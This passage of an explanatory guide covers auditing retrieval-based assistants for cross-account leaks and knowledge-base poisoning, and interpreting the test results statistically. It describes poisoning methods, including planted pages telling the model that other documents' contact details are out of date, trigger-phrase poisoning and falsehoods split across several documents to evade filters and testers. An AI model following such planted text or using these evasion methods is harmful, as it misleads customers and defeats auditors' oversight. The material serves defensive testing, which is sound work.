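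If the assistant instead replies that it can't share customer information, the judge will probably pass it. But the retriever may still have put the hotel's purchase order into the prompt, and a more innocent question might then lead the model to reveal it. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its context, so they count a forbidden piece as a leak as soon as the retriever returns it.

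Leaks are easier to judge when the judge is given the secret. *MemLeak* (2026), a test of whether agents still reveal facts that they should have forgotten, gives three models the fact along with the question and the answer, and counts a leak if at least two find one. Agreement between judges was between 0.73 and 0.91, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges can agree and all be wrong, but these can check the answer against the fact instead of guessing whether a person it names is real.

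### Leaks in real products

Unplanned leaks are often hard to confirm from user reports. According to internal Meta posts described in Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), the company's AI agent Muse sent people chats that seemed meant for others. Employees worried that it could be mixing up conversations between accounts. The posts also describe made-up information about purchases, so a strange message could be someone else's chat or an invention.

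During a Claude outage in early June 2026, several developers said that Anthropic's API had returned answers to other people's requests. 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026) describes a screenshot in which a user's window showed an unrelated article about sport in Colombia. The reports were unconfirmed, and VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* treats the outage as a model availability problem. In *GPT-5 “Retry” Behavior and Cross-Session Context Contamination*, Aharon reproduced odd behaviour in ChatGPT across several accounts after sending over-long messages and pressing Retry, but did not confirm that any real user's data had leaked. An irrelevant answer is only weak evidence of a leak, because a model that receives an empty or damaged prompt may answer a question that nobody asked. An answer containing a marker from another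 account would confirm a leak.

The cause is clearer when researchers test a system they can inspect. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined a service in which groups of AI agents at one company save memories. Its rules let only agents with trust level 2 or higher read another group's memories, but an agent at level 1 could read them too. The code checked that the memory belonged to the same company but did not check which agent was asking, although the system had already identified it. After a fix on May 31, 2026, all 36 repeated attempts failed.

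This case shows why the two-account test needs Ben as well as Carla. A tester who checked only for leaks between companies would have missed the flaw. Even a test with Ben might have missed it if he asked only ordinary questions, because the agent fetched the memory directly by its ID.

A flaw that OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT on October 26, 2026, had even less to do with retrieval. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) explains that an attacker could put a malicious script in a public chat and send someone the link. If the victim opened it while logged in, the script could copy their private chats to another server. The researchers who found the flaw tried it only on their own accounts. A two-account test would not have found it, because the data left through the victim's browser and never appeared in an answer.

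Some chats are exposed even though the system kept sessions and customers separate. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude conversations had appeared in Google's search results. Users had chosen to share all of these chats by link, which gave each one its own web address.

Documents can leak without going through the retriever. *When GPT Spills the Tea* studied custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which their makers can add files, and found five ways information about those files could leak, including retrieval. When the maker had turned on the Code Interpreter tool, attackers could download the original files with a success rate of 95.95%.

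### Leaks and poisoning

If Carla receives Anna's marker, the system isn't keeping its customers' data separate. This doesn't show that anyone has planted a false document. The hotel's address was true, but the café owner had no right to see it.

A leak does show how poisoning could spread. If a missing filter lets Anna's purchase order reach Carla, it could also let a false document reach her, and anyone who can open a trade account could try to change other customers' answers. A leaky cache is less useful to an attacker because it passes on only answers the assistant has already given. The attacker would first have to get the assistant to give a false answer, then wait for someone else to ask nearly the same question.

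If the retailer's system leaks information from trade accounts to consumers, the trade terms become a more plausible source of the "90 days". The tester could then ask, as a consumer, which conditions apply to the 90 days and look for any that appear only in the trade contract. If no marker crosses between accounts, the planted page may still be among the retailer's public policies, which every customer can read.

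## Paired questions and planted documents

Each possible cause of the "90 days" answer lies in a different part of the system, so a tester can change one part at a time and see whether the answer changes. Outside testers can vary the question or the account on their own, as in the marker test, but they need the operator's help to switch off retrieval or change a document.

Because some answers differ by chance, the tester should first ask the whole set of questions twice without changing anything. If three answers out of 24 differ between those two rounds, three differences after a change are little evidence that the change caused them.

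### The same question with and without retrieval

The tester asks each question twice with the same model and wording, once as usual and once with retrieval switched off so that the generator receives no documents. *SMA* (2025) assumes that auditors can do this because many deployed systems have such a switch. It combines the switch with small changes to the input to work out whether information in an answer came from the model's training, the document store or the user's question.

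If "90 days" disappears from the answer when retrieval is off, a retrieved text probably caused the model to give that figure. If the figure remains, the model can produce it without any document, and this comparison can't show whether the store also contains a page with the same figure.

If retrieval is switched off but the prompt still instructs the model to answer only from the supplied text, the model may decline to answer, and the tester won't learn what it would have guessed. *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related effect in a Llama model, which could answer several questions with no context but refused when the context was irrelevant. It therefore helps to add a third condition in which the generator receives unrelated pages. The operator can also remove the instruction in a test copy.

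An operator who can run the retriever and generator separately can test which one causes a wrong answer. Promptfoo shows how to call the retriever alone, or the generator alone with a fixed context. If the retailer's generator receives only the true returns page and still answers "90 days", the fault is in the generator.

Without the operator's help, a tester who knows which model the assistant uses can ask that model the same questions through its maker's API. This comparison is weaker because the retailer's prompt, settings and model version may all differ from the tester's.

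None of these comparisons shows that the retrieved text was planted, because a figure from a genuine page would also disappear when retrieval was turned off.

### The same question before and after a content update

To find out whether a particular page is responsible, the operator can remove it. Suppose a citation has led the retailer to a page with the 90-day window. The tester writes 24 wordings of the returns question and asks each one once, in a new session. The retailer's engineers then remove the page, rebuild the index and clear any saved answers, and the tester asks all 24 again. The table shows invented results:

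| | "90 days" after removal | Another answer after removal |
|---|---|---|
| **"90 days" before removal** | 1 | 10 |
| **Another answer before removal** | 1 | 12 |

The number of "90 days" answers fell from 11 to 2. Eleven wordings changed category: ten stopped producing "90 days" and one started. If nothing but chance separated the two rounds, a change in either direction would be equally likely, as with a coin toss. The probability that 11 tosses split at least as unevenly as 10 to 1 is

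p = 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹ = 24 / 2,048 ≈ 0.012

There is one way for all 11 changes to go in the same direction and 11 ways for exactly one to differ. The factor of 2 covers the same splits in the opposite direction. This is the exact McNemar test.

The test uses one answer per wording because repeated answers to the same wording aren't independent. In the earlier set of ten wordings, most of the variation came from the wording, so the 50 answers gave far less information than 50 independent answers would have.

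A p-value of 0.012 makes chance an unlikely explanation, but something other than the page could be the cause. The vendor may have changed the model on the same afternoon, or rebuilding the index may have removed other old content. To check for a model change, the tester can ask about an unrelated fact, such as the delivery fee, in both rounds. To check the effect of rebuilding, the engineers can rebuild the index once before they remove the page. They can also put the page back in a test copy and see whether the error returns.

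The tester should choose the wordings in advance and ask all of them both times, rather than retest only the 11 that went wrong. A wording that produces "90 days" half the time has an even chance of looking fixed on the next try even if nobody has changed anything.

If the answers don't change at all, the engineers should first confirm that the new index is in use. The two remaining "90 days" answers could come from a second page or from the model itself.

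Without the operator's help, a tester can ask the same questions every week and record when the answers change. If only the answer about the return window changes, the retailer can look for documents added or edited that week. If answers on many subjects change at once, the cause is more likely to be a new model or setting.

### The same question from different accounts

The assistant should answer "30 days" to a consumer account and "90 days" to a trade account. If both get "90 days", the retriever may be ignoring permissions, or the figure may be on a page that everyone can read.

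To test permissions more directly, AppSec Labs asks questions that only the other account's documents can answer. It varies the phrasing so that the retriever has to match the content rather than an identifier such as an order number. Its warning signs include a citation to a document the user can't open and a refusal that names the restricted source. Such a refusal may mean that the document reached the model and only an instruction kept the model from revealing it. AppSec Labs doesn't count such an instruction as access control.

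Two real accounts usually differ in more than permissions. The application may add the customer's language, past orders or saved conversations to the prompt, and any of these can change the search or the answer. The tester should therefore use new accounts that differ only in their permissions. Alternating which account asks first also helps, because a cached answer could hide a real difference.

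### The same question with and without a suspected trigger

Suppose customers complain that the assistant won't discuss returns when they mention a gift card, which could indicate a trigger-dependent attack. The tester can ask "How long do I have to return a jacket?" and then "How long do I have to return a jacket I bought with a gift card?", repeating the pair with other products and wordings.

Even in a clean system, the added phrase may lead the retriever to different pages, and the retailer may have separate rules for gift cards. The tester therefore needs control phrases, such as "with a voucher", "with a debit card" and "as a birthday present". If the system refuses nearly every wording that includes "gift card" and none of the controls, the cause could be a trigger. It could also be a genuine but badly written page about gift cards, especially if the retriever matches keywords.

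This comparison works only if the tester already suspects a phrase. Trying many phrases produces false alarms. With 40 harmless phrases and a significance threshold of 0.05, about two would seem to have an effect. Any phrase that seems to have an effect needs a second test with new wordings.

### Planting a harmless false document

With the operator's consent, the tester can also add a false document and ask for its contents from another account. AppSec Labs first lists every source the system indexes, including wikis, support tickets and customer uploads, and who can write to each. It then plants a document that is relevant to a common question and contains an instruction. A second user asks the question, and the tester checks whether the system retrieves the document and follows the instruction. The test requires write access to one of the sources and an index the operator can rebuild afterwards.

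A false page about a product that doesn't exist is unlikely to mislead real customers, and its contents are hard to guess. Kwok, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both advantages in *SentinelRAG*, which adds entries about invented things to a document collection so that its owner can later detect whether someone else's RAG system has copied the collection. In systems without these entries, at most 1% of answers matched them by chance, compared with up to 29% for an older method that makes false claims about real things.

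The invented entries also interfered less with ordinary use. When the researchers added 50 entries to a store of 1,000 documents, about 10% of ordinary questions retrieved a different set of documents, compared with more than 80% for the older method.

A tester who asks n questions and gets m matching answers can calculate the probability of at least m matches by chance:

p = Σ C(n, i) p₀ⁱ (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

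Here p₀ is the chance of a match on one question, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. Kwok and colleagues cautiously set p₀ to 0.02 for their own method, which asks about invented things, and 0.30 for the older method, which asks about real ones. Three matches in five questions would then give p ≈ 0.00008 for their method and 0.16 for the older one.

The tester can also control p₀ by choosing the false value at random. If the warranty length for an invented product is picked at random from 100 options, a system that never received the page has at most a 1% chance of giving the right one. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) applies the same reasoning to training data. A test limits false positives to 1% by requiring the planted string to rank in the top 1% of all the strings the tester could have planted.

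The retailer wants to know whether a planted page could outweigh its real returns policy, but an invented product has no true page to compete with the false one. The tester can safely imitate that competition by planting two pages that give different return windows for the same invented product, one as the "true" page and the other as the attacker's.

### Three tools for planted documents

Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* documents the file-rewriting utility mentioned earlier. *RAG Poisoning* by Mend, a software security company, describes a test with one legitimate and one malicious file. VexRAG, an early-stage open-source tool, attacks the index itself.

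| Tool | What goes in | What the tester measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Existing documents and, optionally, a goal; the tool returns poisoned copies | Whether answers show the intended result, such as a false support address | Permission to add files, or control of the prompt |
| Mend | A legitimate file and a malicious one, both relevant to the same question | How closely the answer matches a target answer | Permission to add two files, then questions and answers only |
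| VexRAG | Poisoned passages, written directly into the index | Whether the system's answers are still correct | Write access to the index of an isolated copy |

Promptfoo's poisoned copies use several techniques, such as adding a note to the model that the email addresses in all other documents are out of date, or repeating urgent keywords to make the document rank higher. The tester can also insert the copies directly into the prompt instead of adding them to the knowledge base. This skips retrieval, so it shows only how the generator treats the text. Promptfoo's utility sends each document in full to a remote service and has no local alternative, so testers need the owner's permission before using it on confidential files.

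Mend's example plants false bank details, including an account number. A wrong account number is easy to recognise, and a system is very unlikely to produce it by guessing. The automated questioner has access to both files and the target answer and can retry after a failure, so it can tune its questions in a way that ordinary customers don't. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be 67%. Testers should therefore report the success rate per attempt and check that the question didn't contain the target answer.

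VexRAG generates its passages with two published attacks, PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG. It writes them straight into the index, so they bypass file checks and splitting, the first two links in the chain described earlier. A high success rate therefore overstates the risk from someone who can only upload a file. The tool removes its passages by default, but an interrupted run can leave them behind. Its documentation warns against using it on production or shared indexes.

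### Vulnerable is not the same as poisoned

Suppose the tester uploads a false page about an invented cabinet from one trade account, and the assistant repeats its contents to another account in 14 out of 20 tries. Anyone with the same upload rights could probably do this, so the system is vulnerable. But the result isn't evidence that anyone else has done it, because the only planted page the tester has found is their own.

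A system that passes may still be poisoned. The 90-day page may have entered the store before the operator started checking files, or an employee may have added it by a route the tester didn't try. The 90-day page may also be better written than the tester's page, or match customers' questions more closely.

The removal experiment differs from the planted-page test because it involves a page that was already in the store and an error that customers were already seeing. Auditors should report the two kinds of finding separately. They can describe a weakness by writing "a test page changed 14 of 20 answers", but "data poisoning found" would suggest an attack that nobody has shown.

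A planted-document test can still help the retailer look for an existing page. If files uploaded from trade accounts affect the answers consumers get, those uploads are worth searching first. The test also shows whether the tester's questions can reveal a page known to be there. If they can't, finding nothing with them is weak evidence that no other such page exists.

### Asking whether a particular page is in the store

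Sometimes the retailer has a copy of a suspicious page, such as an archived forum thread or an attachment from a supplier's email, but can't search the vendor's store for it. It can then use membership inference, which estimates from a system's answers whether a particular document is in its store. Researchers mostly study it as a privacy attack, because even the presence of a patient's record in a store can be confidential.

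Early methods asked the system directly whether it had a text. Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024), in *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, put the text into a yes-or-no question about whether it appeared in the context. With a store of medical questions, a small Llama 3 model answered "yes" for 95% of the texts in the store, but also for 20% of those that weren't. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse such questions, the rate for stored texts fell to 9%. A "no" or a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a text is absent.

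Later methods test whether the system knows what the document contains. Naseh and colleagues had a language model write 30 yes-or-no questions about each document, and a second model answer them with the document in front of it. They then put the questions to the RAG system and calculated

score = (matching answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / number of questions

where λ sets the penalty for not knowing. A high score suggests that the document is in the store.

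Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, ask five open questions instead. Software splits each answer into statements, and a model trained to compare texts checks whether the document supports at least one of them. Each question begins with a summary of the document to help the retriever find it. Because the summary could give the answers away, the researchers also ran the test with retrieval switched off. With one Llama model, the AUROC (here the chance that a document in the store scores higher than one that isn't) fell from 0.80–0.94 to 0.48–0.52, about the same as guessing. So the signal came from the retrieved documents rather than the summary.

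In *E-MIA*, Guan, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) set a 28-question exam on exact details such as numbers, dates and names. The exam mixes fill-in-the-blank, true-or-false and two kinds of multiple-choice questions, and software grades it by matching text patterns.

| Method | Questions per document | AUROC | Stored documents found when 1% of absent ones are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | 1 | 0.74–0.89 | No adjustable threshold |
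| Naseh and colleagues | 30 | 0.93–0.995 | 26–91% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | 0.76–0.99 | 31–91% |
| Guan and colleagues | 28 | 0.98–1.00 | 91–99.8% |

The ranges cover different models and document collections. The three later studies used the same collections of scientific and medical texts, and generators with only 2 to 14 billion parameters. A larger model might answer more of the questions from memory, which would make it look as if the knowledge base contained documents that it doesn't.

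Near-copies are a bigger problem for the retailer. Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the absent documents from their collections before testing, but absent documents still tended to score higher when the collection contained something very similar. They also warn that documents of two or three lines don't contain enough material for 30 questions. A planted returns page may be both short and a close copy of the real one.

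Jovanović, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *Ward*, tested this problem with fictional news articles. They asked whether a RAG system's store contained an owner's collection of 200 articles. When each article had its own facts, a simple method with one question per article was always right. When groups of four articles shared the same facts, it reported absent collections as present, and in one setting it did so every time. In their own solution, the owner watermarks the articles by rewriting them with a model that slightly favours a secret set of words, then checks whether those words are unusually common in the system's answers. This method gave the right result in all the main experiments, but it can't identify an attacker's page because the owner has to mark the documents before they enter the store.

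The retailer can use only the details that differ from its genuine pages. If the suspicious page copies the returns policy but changes "30" to "90", the retailer would learn no more from membership inference than from an ordinary question about the return window. Membership inference could confirm the presence of a longer page that also contains, say, a $7.80 return fee, an unfamiliar warehouse address and a form number found nowhere else.

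The tester should ask for these details with open or fill-in-the-blank questions. Guan and colleagues found that the fill-in-the-blank format suited numbers and other exact details. This format also avoids revealing the figure in the question. As a control, the tester can write a decoy page with the same kinds of invented details and never upload it. If the assistant gives six of eight details from the suspicious page and none of the eight from the decoy, the suspicious page, or another page with the same details, is very probably in the store.

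A failure to match is weaker evidence, because the retriever may not return the page for those questions, or the tester's account may not have permission to see it. A security filter may also block the questions, and its refusals could make a stored page look absent. One filter that Nguyen and colleagues tested flagged 99% of their questions on one collection, along with 88% of ordinary ones.

A match doesn't identify who wrote the page or why, since the retailer's forgotten holiday offer could pass the same test.

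## How much a result proves

A wrong answer is evidence of a false page only if the assistant would give fewer wrong answers without one. Korn's experiment measured one system with and without false pages. With a clean store, the plain system failed to answer 8% of the questions correctly. It gave the attacker's answer 32.8% of the time with one ordinary false passage per question, and 83.0% of the time with one optimised document.

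### One wrong answer

Suppose the retailer's customers ask 10,000 different questions, and false pages target 100 of them. This 1% share is an assumption, and the tester needs one to interpret any answer. If the assistant behaved like the plain system and the false pages were ordinary ones, about 33 of the 100 targeted questwould get the false answer. About 792 of the other 9,900 questions would also get wrong answers, without any false page. If a tester asks one question at random and gets a wrong answer, the probability that the question was targeted is therefore 33 / (33 + 792), or about 4%. For optimised pages, it is 83 / (83 + 792), or about 9.5%.

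Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation in general form. Write F for the event that a false page targets the question, and W for a wrong answer:

P(F | W) = P(W | F) P(F) / [P(W | F) P(F) + P(W | not F) P(not F)]

The answer multiplies the odds of F by the likelihood ratio, P(W | F) / P(W | not F). Here that ratio is 0.328 / 0.08 = 4.1 for an ordinary page and 0.83 / 0.08 = 10.4 for an optimised one.

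A wrong answer is stronger evidence of poisoning if the tester doesn't count hedges and non-answers as wrong. The 8% consists of 3.5% wrong answers, 1.7% hedges and 2.8% non-answers. Under the stricter count, the share of questions answered wrongly is 3.5% with a clean store, 23.1% with the ordinary passage and 72.5% with the optimised document. A wrong answer then raises the same 1% prior (the probability before the answer came in) to about 6% for the ordinary passage and 17% for the optimised document.

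Even an attack that always succeeded would raise the figure only to 11% if every wrong, hedged or missing answer still counted. Cutting the assistant's ordinary failure rate from 8% to 1% would raise it to 25% for ordinary pages and 46% for optimised ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) described the same problem in computer security. It argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector, because attacks make up so little of what it examines.

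### A more specific observation

Suppose two differently worded questions about the return fee both produce $7.80 instead of $4.35, and both answers cite the same page, which the retailer has no record of publishing. Even with a false page in the store, this result is less likely than a plain wrong answer, because the retriever has to return the page twice and the assistant has to cite it twice. The chance might be 10% with a false page and 0.05% without one. These figures are invented, but their ratio of 200 would raise the probability that the store contains a false page from a prior of 1% to 67%.

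| Prior | Any failure, ordinary page | Any failure, optimised page | Same odd fee twice, with the unknown citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 4% | 9.5% | 67% |
| 10% | 31% | 54% | 96% |

An unusual fee like $7.80 is not evidence of poisoning by itself. If an attacker could choose any of 100 fees and a model that is guessing could produce any of the same 100, $7.80 is equally unlikely in both cases and doesn't change the ratio. It becomes evidence if the system gives the same figure when the question is reworded, or if the figure also appears elsewhere, such as in a supplier's email.

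The tester also cannot work out separate ratios for the repeated fee and the citation and multiply them. A model that has invented a fee may well attach a bad link to it, so the two tend to occur together even in a clean system.

The result depends heavily on the 0.05% figure, which is hard to verify. If the true figure were 0.5%, the result would be 17% instead of 67%. A tester can try to measure the rate with questions that no document could answer, but supporting 0.05% would take about 6,000 such questions without a single comparable coincidence. With 200 questions and no coincidences, the tester could say only that the rate is probably below 1.5%, and the result would change from 67% to "at least 6%".

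### Repeats of one question

Models repeat their own errors, as Tan and colleagues found, so when a model answers "90 days" three times, the second and third answers are largely predictable from the first and add little evidence. Suppose a model without a false page repeats a wrong answer 70% of the time, and a model with one does so 90% of the time. The first answer multiplies the odds by 4.1, but each repeat multiplies them by only 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.3, so the three answers together raise the probability from 1% to about 6%. Three independent answers would raise it to 41%.

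Statisticians have a standard correction for grouped answers, which Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies to safety tests. For groups of m answers with a correlation of ρ within a group, the effective number of answers is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

In the earlier invented test, with ten wordings asked five times each, ρ is about 0.81, so the 50 answers carry as much information as about 12 independent ones. Kaur warns that this effective number is only a rough guide, and that a tester who needs an exact interval should model the dependence directly.

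Reports are often unclear about the unit they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a plain refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the card supports an estimate per prompt but not per response, which is what a user receives. The retailer's result can also be correctly reported either way. The assistant gave "90 days" at least once for 5 of the 10 wordings, and in 22 of the 50 answers.

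### When nothing goes wrong

If an attacker has targeted one question among the 10,000, a tester who picks 300 at random has a 3% chance of including it. The system also has to give the false answer when asked. At the attack success rates above, the chance of seeing the false answer is about 1% for an ordinary page and 2.5% for an optimised one. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that such a page existed should still put it at 49% or more after 300 correct answers.

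A clean result does limit how many answers can be wrong. If a share p of questions produce errors, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the usual 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

For n = 300 the bound is about 1%, so about 100 of the 10,000 questions could still go wrong. If each targeted question produced the false answer only a third of the time, there could be about 300 of them within the same bound.

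In practice, a test is unlikely to produce zero failures. A system with an 8% failure rate would fail on about 24 of the 300 questions even if the knowledge base contained no false pages. The bound then applies only to failures the tester cannot trace to a harmless cause, and a tester who sees only the outputs often has to guess at the cause.

Kaur works out how many clean answers it takes to shift the odds between two hypotheses, one with a given rate of bad answers and the other with half that rate:

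| Rate of bad answers | Odds cut to a half | Odds cut to a tenth | Odds cut to a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

A few hundred questions are quite good at detecting widespread corruption, and Kaur objects to critics who call such tests nearly worthless. But they are very unlikely to find a single planted page. If the retailer had a fixed list of 10,000 questions, it could ask them all, since machine time is cheap. Finding 10,000 reference answers would cost much more, and the test would still cover only one wording of each question.

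The bound also covers only the kind of question the tester asked. Three hundred correct answers about returns are not evidence that the system answers correctly about bank details. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those sets are meant to resemble attacks, so this isn't a fault in itself, but a retailer's result on a standard set doesn't measure the error rate for its customers.

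### Asking what an attacker would target

A tester is much more likely to detect poisoning if they can guess the target. Suppose the tester replaces the random sample with 300 questions about refunds, prices, payment details and support numbers, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the list includes any question an attacker would target. Asking each question once would then expose an optimised page 58% of the time and an ordinary one 23% of the time. If the tester initially put the chance of poisoning at 50%, a clean result would lower it to about 30% for an optimised page or 44% for an ordinary one, compared with 49% for random questions.

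This all depends on the 70%, which is a judgement about motive. It is a reasonable estimate for a fraudster who wants customers to call a false number, but a former employee with a grudge might prefer to make the assistant insult people, and a competitor might slant its advice about kettles. An attacker who has seen the list, perhaps because the tester took it from a public tool, can target a question that isn't on it. A clean result on hand-picked questions also gives no bound for the other 9,700 questions, so it makes sense to keep some randomly chosen questions in the test and report the two results separately.

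The tester can replace part of this judgement with a measurement. Kaur recommends running the whole procedure on a system known to have the fault, and estimating how often it also raises the alarm on a sound one. With the operator's help, the tester could prepare 20 test copies of the store that each contain a planted page, and 20 that don't. If the procedure finds the page in 16 of the first group and raises a false alarm in 2 of the second, a clean result on the live system multiplies the odds by

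(1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.22

which takes an even chance down to 18%. This is much stronger than 300 random questions, provided the real attacker's page resembles the planted ones. The whole procedure counts as one trial, even if it involves 100 questions, because a tester who chooses each question in the light of the last answer isn't making 100 independent attempts.

### Errors in grading

The calculations so far assume that every grade is correct. Korn checked an LLM judge against human labels on 384 answers and found 86.5% agreement, but this varied a lot between categories. The judge flagged 55 of the 57 answers that people had marked as confidently wrong, with six false alarms. It also flagged all 16 answers in which people had found that the system answered correctly and pointed out a problem with its sources, but with 17 false alarms, a precision of about 48.5%. Korn therefore treats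 the reported rates of noticed contradictions as upper limits and roughly halves them.

That category matters to the retailer because an assistant that says "one of our pages gives a different period" has more or less told the tester that the knowledge base contains two return windows. If the retailer's judge were no better at spotting such remarks, about half of the answers it flagged would be false positives, so a person should read every answer it flags.

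An overall agreement rate can hide much lower agreement on some kinds of output. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two judge passes over 600 outputs agreed 71.3% of the time. They agreed on 90% of the outputs with no failure, but on only 8% of those with needless extra computation and none of those in which an early mistake had quietly spread through the reasoning. Common, easy cases dominate the average, but a poisoning test is mostly meant to detect rare ones.

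The direction of a judge's errors also matters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) had people check an LLM judge's grades for answers to legal questions. The judge and the people agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the judge failed an answer that people accepted, often because its wording was less specific than the reference. These cases made up 10.8% of all answers. Since 28% of the answers were actually wrong, most of the judge's fail grades were still right. If only 1% had been wrong, the same error rates would have made about 94% of its fail grades false.

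A tester can correct the total for this. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an old formula from medical statistics. If the judge passes a share p of the answers, the estimated share of correct answers is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where q₁ is the chance that the judge passes a correct answer and q₀ the chance that it fails an incorrect one. Suppose the retailer's judge passes 240 of 300 answers and errs at the rates in the legal study, so q₁ = 0.85 and q₀ = 0.97. The assistant's accuracy is then about 94%, well above the raw 80%. Of the 60 answers that the judge failed, only about 18 are really wrong.

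The formula doesn't identify which 18. It also needs estimates of q₀ and q₁, which come from hand-labelled answers and are uncertain. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge wrongly passes 30% of bad answers, and narrowing the interval to 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled answers. The labels also have to suit the system being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one set of calibration labels for two different models can make the worse one look better, with high apparent confidence. The retailer runs a similar risk if it calibrates a judge on its old assistant and reuses the figures for the new one.

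No formula helps if the judge never fails anything. In that case q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, and the denominator is zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports this happening in a live agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the automatic pass/fail check had flagged none. In another batch, the check caught two of nine recurring problems.

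In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind this result recorded a suspected bug in 125. Its scoring sheet had no category for problems such as a wrong shopping cart, so it filed nearly all of those under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check then ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule. A vendor that reports no failures may have a similar setup, so the first thing to ask is what would have counted as a failure.

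Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) inserted 416 known errors into the records of AI agents doing hospital tasks and had six judges review the records. The strongest judge flagged faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than correct ones. Using all six raised that difference only to about 85 points, because they mostly made the same mistakes. If 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct; if 5% were faulty, 63% would be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same overlap between different kinds of grader. In 84 cases where a cheaper grading model was wrong with high confidence, the median verdict of three LLM judges was the same wrong answer 73 times.

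Judges do much better on narrow questions. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) asked a judge only whether a reported software flaw matched the evidence for a known one, and the judge agreed with two security researchers on 48 of 50 findings. Similarly, the retailer's tester can give the judge the true return window and ask whether the answer states a different one. Fixed rules can also catch errors that judges miss. In Ghafouri's test, a majority of the judges found 87% of the errors, and adding a rule-based checker raised this to 97%. The checker had the full patient records, so a tester who has only the answers can't expect as much from a search for wrong numbers.

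### Poison that avoids the test

An attacker can make a false page unlikely to show up in a test, for example by tying it to a trigger phrase. If the phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 customer questions, a random sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including it. If the phrase is the name of one particular trade customer, no sample of consumers' questions will include it, however large. The 3/n bound still holds for ordinary questions, but it doesn't apply to questions that contain the phrase.

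A second method spreads the falsehood across several documents. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, wrote five documents for each targeted question and could use about 24 of every 120 words for the manipulation. For example, one document stressed details that made the false claim plausible, another blurred the line between the true answer and the false one, and a third treated the claim as background. For the retailer, no document would need to state the policy outright. The set might include a review by someone who sent back a coat in week ten, a blog post about shops with three-month returns, and a repairs page that begins "Once your 90 days are over".

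In tests of 108 combinations of settings, the attack succeeded more often when the retriever passed on more text, because it relies on several weak hints arriving together. Retrieving five pieces of text instead of two raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points on average. Adding a second, clean database lowered it by about 8 points, while poisoning both databases instead of one raised it by 11.

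By the researchers' own measure, most of the text in these documents looked normal, whereas an earlier direct attack was much easier to spot. That measure heavily weights sentences that state the false claim, so documents designed to avoid stating it were bound to score well. The result is better evidence that the documents would get past similar filters than that they would fool a careful human reader.

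A tester with the right reference answer will catch the incorrect "90 days" whether it came from one page or five, but the attack hides the documents responsible, which makes the source harder to find. Each cited page may contain only part of the claim, so a groundedness check could flag the figure as made up by the model. The removal test from the previous section could also mislead the engineers. If they remove one of the five pages and the other four still produce "90 days", they may clear a page that was part of the attack.

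### Different causes, the same outputs

Asking more questions can't separate two causes that produce the same answers. Suppose an attacker copies the retailer's old holiday offer word for word and uploads it. The assistant will treat the copy just as it would treat the original if someone had forgotten to delete it. Each possible answer has the same probability in both cases, so every likelihood ratio is 1. A tester who starts out believing that a forgotten page is 20 times as likely as a planted one will still believe that after 10,000 answers. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how often the assistant says "90 days", but it gives no information about who put the page there.

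In Korn's experiment, the ordinary false passage stands for outdated and mistaken pages as well as planted ones, so the 4% worked out above is the probability of a false page, whether planted or not. The probability of an attack is lower, but the answers don't show by how much.

Better grading doesn't solve this problem because, as Kaur points out, no way of rescoring or combining results can add information that they don't contain. In Ghafouri's study, some of the inserted errors left the agent's final answer unchanged, and judges who saw only that answer flagged the faulty runs no more often than the correct ones. The judges flagged runs readily, including 56% of the correct ones.

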